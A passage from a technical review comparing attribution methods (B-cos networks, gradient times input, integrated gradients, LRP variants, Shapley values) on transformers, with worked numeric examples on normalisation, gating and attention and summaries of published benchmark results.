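which follows from subtracting their two formulas. With these ranges it can't exceed 0.28. The random noise that they added to the data had a standard deviation of 0.5, so even the largest difference looks small beside it. If the features could lie twice as far from the baseline, the largest difference would be eight times as big.

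The fitted networks were also an easy case, because the data had at most eight features, all independent, and 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues also don't express the differences as a share of the attributions. The study supports the modest conclusion that fitting a ReLU network needn't add much to the disagreement between the two methods.

The particle-collision experiment by Hama and colleagues doesn't bear on this conclusion, because their method never differentiates the fitted network.

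### B-cos networks

Bias-free networks with ordinary neurons have not been the main line of recent work. Several groups instead use B-cos networks, which also omit biases but replace the weighted sum with

$$f(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat w^{T} x.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, the usual choice, the neuron's output shrinks as the input turns away from the weights. The output can reach its maximum, the length of the input, only if the input and weights point in the same direction. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

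Holding each cosine factor in a B-cos network fixed at its current value makes every layer linear, so the layers combine into a single set of weights $W(x)$ with output $W(x)\,x$. Each feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes this explanation as complete because no bias term is left over.

A B-cos neuron also satisfies the condition of the homogeneity theorem. Multiplying the input by a positive number leaves its angle to the weights unchanged, so the output scales by the same factor. Gradient times input therefore equals integrated gradients from zero. Both can still differ from the network's built-in explanation, because the cosine factor changes with the input and the gradient includes that change.

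A neuron with $B = 2$ and weights (1, 0) receives the input $(a, b) = (3, 4)$. The input has length 5, so the cosine of its angle with the weights is 3/5, and the output is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Baseline Shapley from zero | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

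All the attributions sum to the output, but they give $b$ different values. Raising $b$ from 0 to 4 lowers the output from 3 to 1.8 because it turns the input vector away from the weight vector. The B-cos contributions don't reflect this effect because $b$ has a weight of zero. With $B = 1$, all the methods in the table would give (3, 0). Setting $B$ above 1 makes B-cos explanations easier to read, but it also makes them differ from the gradient.

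*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, argues for this trade. A ReLU network also has a set of weights for each input, but those weights needn't resemble anything in the input. Arya and colleagues make the same point about bias-free ReLU networks, arguing that an exact summary is of limited use if people can't interpret it.

Omitting the bias parameters doesn't always remove the biases. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) measured the bias terms in B-cos networks with different kinds of normalisation. In some models, including ones with batch normalisation, these terms made up most of the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes, so an explanation that omitted them would have missed the main reason for the network's choice. The study therefore set all bias parameters in its B-cos image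 networks to zero. Even then, some models learned to use the edges of the image to compute constants and add them to the class scores.

B-cos networks code each pixel's colour in six channels, which are red, green, blue and 1 minus each of these. This makes substitutes for bias terms easier to learn. Each channel and its complement add up to 1, so giving them equal weights produces a constant. The explanation credits that constant to the pixel, and the contributions still sum to the output. A zero baseline also doesn't correspond to any image, because a channel and its complement can't both be zero.

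Arya and colleagues avoid the second problem in networks converted from existing ones. They first subtract the average colour, which turns the complement of each channel into its negative, so an input of zero in all six channels represents the average colour. To keep the network's output the same, they give half of each original weight to the channel and minus half to its negative. They then remove the biases, raise $B$ from 1 to 2 and continue training. The converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached it 4.7 times faster for one convolutional network and 9 times faster for a vision transformer. They were often more accurate than the original networks too.

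This weakens the objection that bias-free designs must be less accurate, although the comparison changes the biases, the value of $B$ and the amount of training at the same time. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models in a similar way and reports that, with much less training, their explanations are as faithful as those from B-cos models trained from scratch.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tested 23 attribution methods with a procedure that allows comparisons between networks. It also avoids a common flaw of removal tests, where deleting pixels produces images unlike the training data. Models designed to be explainable scored higher than standard ones, and several standard design choices consistently raised or lowered the scores. Because the benchmark evaluates the network and the attribution method together,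 an explainable model's higher score can't be credited to the absence of bias terms alone.

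## Transformers: which conditions fail, and what has been measured

Many open-weight language models have no bias terms in their weighted sums, as Golden (2025) points out in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. So they meet the condition that ordinary image networks fail. But these models are transformers, a family of networks whose other components invalidate the proofs in different ways.

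A transformer turns each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image. The embeddings then pass through a stack of attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, and normalisation layers keep the numbers at a steady scale. The features are the coordinates of the embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum of its coordinates' attributions.

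### Normalisation

A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its length. With two features, the first output of a simple version is

$$f(a, b) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}.$$

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. Doubling both features doesn't change the output, so the function has degree 0, and by Euler's theorem its gradient-times-input attributions must sum to zero. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so the attributions are 0.384 and −0.384.

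If we hold the length constant at 5, the function is $a/5$ and the attributions are (0.6, 0). For Shapley values with a zero baseline, we take the output at (0, 0) to be 0. The output is 1 with $a$ alone and 0 with $b$ alone. Feature $a$ contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, while $b$ contributes 0 or −0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (0.8, −0.2).

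Integrated gradients with a zero baseline diverges. At a fraction $t$ of the way from zero to the input, the gradient is $1/t$ times the gradient at the input, and the integral of $1/t$ from 0 is infinite. Real layers add a small constant $\delta$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the integral finite, but the attributions depend on $\delta$. Each hundredfold reduction in $\delta$ raises $a$'s attribution by about 0.88 and lowers $b$'s by the same amount.

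| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Baseline Shapley from zero | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, $\delta = 0.01$ | 1.98 | −1.38 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, $\delta = 0.000001$ | 3.75 | −3.15 | 0.60 |

LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total gradient times input below this layer is the total above it multiplied by

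$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 0.000001$, only about a millionth of the total remains.

If a normalisation layer comes first and no residual connection bypasses it, the model's output depends only on the direction of each embedding. Gradient times input then sums to almost exactly zero for every token, however much the token affects the output.

A residual connection adds the embedding, which has degree 1, to the output of a block, which has degree 0 if the block first normalises its input. The sum has no degree, so no fixed factor can make the gradient-times-input scores add up to the model's output. Suppose a block adds $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the first coordinate, and a final layer normalises the result. At (3, 4), the block turns the vector into (3.6, 4), and the first coordinate after the final normalisation is about 0.67. Gradient times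 input gives (0.35, −0.41), which sums to −0.06. This total is neither zero nor the output, and it has the opposite sign to the output.

### Activations and gates

Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Epsilon-LRP uses the ratio of GELU's output to its input, while gradient times input uses its derivative. At $z = 1$, the ratio is 0.84 and the derivative is 1.08. At $z = -1$, they are 0.16 and −0.08, so the two methods pass on relevance with opposite signs.

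Llama 3 and Qwen 3 use Swish, which multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$. Golden describes Swish as homogeneous of degree 1, but doubling $z$ from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.73 to 1.76. The description is correct only if the sigmoid factor is held fixed.

Llama 3's feed-forward blocks are also gated, meaning they multiply two signals computed from the same input. If the signals are $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, their product is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 to each signal, for a total of 12, because the product has degree 2.

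There are at least two ways to correct the total. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) halves the gradient through the product, so each signal gets 3. For this one product, this matches both integrated gradients and the Shapley value from a zero baseline. Golden holds the Swish signal $u$ constant and gives all 6 to $v$. Both corrections are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

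### Attention

An attention head calculates a weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights come from scores $q_i$, which measure how well a query from one token matches the key of each other token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$y = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}}.$$

Softmax isn't homogeneous of any degree. Doubling the scores (1, 0) raises the first weight from 0.73 to 0.88. When both scores are zero, each weight is 1/2, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compares this nonzero output to a hidden bias.

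The attention head also multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input below a head sums to the total above it plus an error. The error is twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights, multiplied by the derivative with respect to the head's output. They assume that the tokens average to zero under these weights, which would make the head's output zero. The result doesn't need this assumption, because the two error terms in their appendix are covariances either way.

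For a small example, take two tokens with values 1 and 0 and a query of about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If each score is the query multiplied by the token's value, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 and the output is 0.75. The covariance is about 0.206, so gradient times input should sum to $0.75 + 2 \times 0.206 = 1.162$. The second token has value 0 and gets nothing from any of these methods, which leaves the first token and the query:

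| Method | First token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.956 | 0.206 | 1.162 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.669 | 0.081 | 0.75 |
| Baseline Shapley from zero | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

### Holding factors constant

Ali and colleagues correct the totals by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass, which leaves the model's output unchanged. An attention head is then a weighted sum with fixed weights, and a normalisation layer is a multiplication by a fixed number. Both have degree 1, so gradient times input on the altered network passes the whole total through them.

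The total is right for the whole model only if the activations and gates get similar treatment. The usual method for GELU and Swish is to hold the ratio of output to input constant, as epsilon-LRP does for any activation. Some of the total still goes to the biases, so *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* suggests testing the software by setting all biases to zero and checking the sum.

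Golden checked the sum on versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, using the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". He held the normalisation factors, attention weights and nonlinear parts of the activations constant and computed the matrix of derivatives for each token's embedding. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. The same calculation with ordinary derivatives, where nothing is held constant, did not reproduce the vector.

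The close match follows from the algebra, because every remaining step is linear and has no bias. The match confirms that the software holds the right factors constant, but it isn't evidence that the models are simple. The title's phrase "locally linear" can mislead, because Golden's matrices reproduce the output only at the input for which he computed them, as he acknowledges, whereas a bias-free ReLU network keeps the same weights throughout a linear region.

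Achtibat and colleagues also hold the normalisation factor constant, and justify this by taking the layer's tangent at zero. In the tangent, each output depends only on its own input, so all of its relevance goes to that input. The tangent is a very poor approximation of the layer. In the example at (3, 4) with $\delta = 0.000001$, it gives an output of 3,000 instead of 0.6. The rule works only because it distributes the actual relevance and uses the tangent just to determine which inputs receive it.

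AttnLRP instead splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The weight's half then passes through the softmax to the query and key. The softmax step uses gradient times input and assigns the rest to the hidden bias. In the two-token example, the first token gets 0.43, the query gets 0.05, and the hidden bias gets the other 0.27. AttnLRP thus gives the query some relevance, but its attributions no longer sum to the output.

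### What the constants leave out

Holding a factor constant makes the attributions add up to the correct total by ignoring how the factor depends on the input. In the normalisation example, $b$ gets an attribution of 0, although removing it would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. In the attention example, the query gets 0, although it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75. The result is the gradient of a different function with the same value at this input.

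This matters when people use the attributions as a substitute for gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) ranks the inputs of a forecasting model by the average absolute value of their relevance. It uses this score in place of the average squared derivative, assuming that the two rise and fall together. That assumption fails in the normalisation example, where the derivative with respect to $b$ is −0.096 but holding the length constant gives $b$ a relevance of zero. The paper also describes its calculation as equivalent to epsilon-LRP up to a rescaling of each layer, which is a weaker claim than saying the attributions are identical.

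The attributions also depend on which factor is held constant, even when the function is the same. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ at $(a, b) = (2, 3)$, they are (0, 6) if $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is the gate, and so held constant, and (6, 0) if $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is.

The equal split avoids that choice but depends on the order of multiplication, as the step-by-step Shapley calculation did. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows this with the same product, $x_1x_2x_3$, and gets the same unequal shares. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the equal split matches Shapley values for a product handled in one step, but an attention head multiplies in two steps, first queries by keys and then the resulting weights by values.

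The same study tested the effect on images of handwritten digits, using two attention networks without softmax. The networks shared all their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. Their attributions were perfectly correlated under integrated gradients, which depends only on the function a network computes, but had a correlation of only 0.79 under AttnLRP.

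### Conservation and removal tests

Ali and colleagues compared the summed attributions with the output on two trained transformers. One classified the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and the other recognised handwritten digits from graphs of small image patches. When they held the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, the sums were close to the output. Ordinary gradient times input gave sums that were not close to the output, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it.

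Small errors remained after the repair, and Ali and colleagues attributed them to bias terms. Their method also keeps the ordinary derivative of the activation functions, so if the networks used GELU, that would have contributed to the errors too.

They then started from an empty input, restored its parts in order of attribution, and measured the average probability of the correct class. A higher average means the method ranked the important parts earlier.

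| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation factors held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation layers. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the score slightly on two of these datasets and lowered it slightly on the other two. This fits the proofs, because a normalisation layer removes almost the whole total, while the error from attention depends on a covariance that may be small.

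Achtibat and colleagues tested larger models. For image classification, film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles, they removed features from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. For question answering on the SQuAD dataset, they counted how often the token with the largest attribution was in the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
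|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights held constant | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

These scores depend only on how a method ranks the features. If gradient times input were a fixed positive multiple of integrated gradients, as it is on a homogeneous function with a zero baseline, the two methods would score the same. On LLaMa 2 their scores differ by far more than the reported margins of error, so the methods must rank the tokens differently. Part of the difference could be approximation error, since integrated gradients is hard to approximate when normalisation makes the gradient grow as the input approaches zero.

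Most of AttnLRP's lead on the vision model comes from the gamma rule, which it also used in that model's weighted sums. When Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule to the method with constant attention weights, that method's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. Only the remaining 0.13 comes from how AttnLRP handles attention. AttnLRP's lead on Mixtral is much larger, and they link it to the model's gated blocks and to the softmax that routes tokens between its expert layers.

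### Removing one token at a time

In one comparison, attributions that held the attention weights constant correlated best with occlusion. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* masked one token at a time in BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and measured the drop in the score. On SST-2, the average correlation with these drops was 0.52 for constant attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer IMDB reviews, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00.

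The study attributes much of AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax step. Holding the attention weights constant in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised AttnLRP's correlation on SST-2 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. The study suggests that a tangent approximates the softmax poorly when attention is spread evenly over many tokens, because removing a token can then have a large effect that small changes don't reveal.

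An attribution that matches the effect of removing single tokens isn't guaranteed to do well when many tokens are removed. In the study's test on SST-2, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better than the single-token drops did, scoring 0.83 against 0.78. On IMDB, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and the single-token drops 3.14, while the LRP variant that holds attention weights constant scored 6.75. The choice between the two LRP variants therefore depends on the dataset and the test.

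The correlations for integrated gradients may also be too low. The study scaled each attribution map to sum to 1 before comparing it with the drops. If a map's total is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of every attribution and therefore the sign of the correlation. This could help explain the surprising correlation of −0.37 between integrated gradients and occlusion on the digit networks without softmax.

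### Replacing parts of the model's computation

Researchers also use these rules to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's output with its output on another prompt, and record the change in the model's score. This is occlusion of an internal component, with the second prompt as the baseline. Patching requires a new run for every component, so researchers often estimate the change in score by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient. Jafari and colleagues replace that gradient with LRP's coefficient.

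The experiment used eight models with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must work out who receives an object, such as "[B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", with the two names swapped in the second prompt. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 using the ordinary gradient and 0.956 using LRP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted changes are the right size.

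The improvement may occur because swapping two names changes the direction of the model's internal vectors more than their length, though Jafari and colleagues didn't test this. In the normalisation example, holding the length constant is more accurate than the gradient when only the direction changes. Moving from (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves the length at 5 and raises the output by 0.4. Holding the length constant predicts this rise exactly, while the gradient predicts 0.64. But moving from (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes only the length, and the gradient correctly predicts no change in the output, while holding the length constant predicts a rise of 0.6.

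Completeness doesn't carry over to this use either. With its factors held constant, the model is a weighted sum $W(x)\,x$ whose coefficients depend on the prompt. Multiplying those coefficients by the difference between two prompts gives $W(x)\,x' - f(x)$, which equals the real change in output only if $W(x)\,x'$ equals $f(x')$. The predicted change therefore depends on which prompt the comparison starts from. In the last example, starting from (6, 8) instead of (3, 4) changes the prediction from a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 0.3, although the real change is zero both ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses similar replacement rules, including the halved gradient for gated products, but computes the coefficients on the altered prompt.

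Jafari and colleagues also compared LRP with integrated gradients, on a task where the small model Pythia-70M had to choose the correct verb form. Each method selected a set of internal features, and the test measured how much of the model's performance remained when only that set was active. The two methods did about equally well, though LRP needed a single backward pass and integrated gradients used ten steps. This supports using LRP to select features with less computation, but it doesn't show that the two methods give the same attributions.

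### What a zero embedding means

A zero embedding doesn't correspond to any ordinary token. It is also an awkward starting point for integrated gradients, because normalisation undoes most of the scaling along the path. In the normalisation example with $\delta = 0.000001$, 99.98% of the change in the output happens in the first 1% of the path from zero to (3, 4), where the vector is very short.

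Sampling can miss that part. With 50 evenly spaced points, starting 1% of the way along the path, integrated gradients gives about (2.26, −2.26) instead of (3.75, −3.15). The estimated attributions sum to almost zero, so the usual check against the change in output would reveal the error. Adding points near zero would fix the sum, but the attributions would still depend on $\delta$.

Residual connections also mean that the path doesn't simply pass through weaker versions of the text. A residual connection adds the embeddings to a block's output. If the block normalises its input, its output stays about the same size as the embeddings shrink. Near the baseline, the sum therefore consists mostly of the block's output, which still reflects the direction of the original embeddings.

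Some transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, so "zero baseline" can loosely refer to two different inputs. Setting the sum to zero removes both the word and its position, while setting only the token embedding to zero removes the word but keeps the position.

The repaired methods also have an implicit zero baseline, since their attributions sum to the whole output. They avoid the numerical problem by fixing the normalisation factors and attention weights at their values for the actual input. The zero baseline therefore applies to the altered linear network and does not indicate what the original model would output for empty text.

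The experiments above removed tokens in other ways. Ali and colleagues replaced them with a marker for unknown words, the BERT study masked them so that other tokens couldn't attend to them, and Jafari and colleagues used another prompt. When integrated gradients uses one baseline and tokens are removed by another method, low agreement can reflect the choice of baseline as much as the attribution method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because of this dependence on the baseline. It argues that users normally have no correct answer to help them choose one.

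### Comparisons with Shapley values

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most text, since even a 20-token sentence has about a million subsets. Achtibat and colleagues therefore used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, and ran it only on vision transformers because larger language models would have required too much computation. On ViT-B-16, KernelSHAP scored 4.71 in the removal test, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP and 1.54 for integrated gradients.

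They compared how well each method ranked the image's features, not the attributions themselves, so the test doesn't measure how far AttnLRP is from Shapley values. It also doesn't show that exact Shapley values would do worse than AttnLRP, since KernelSHAP adds sampling error and its result depends on how it fills in missing patches. Ali and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues and the BERT study didn't compute Shapley values at all. A direct comparison would need the same baseline for every method and an input short enough to run the model on every subset of its tokens.
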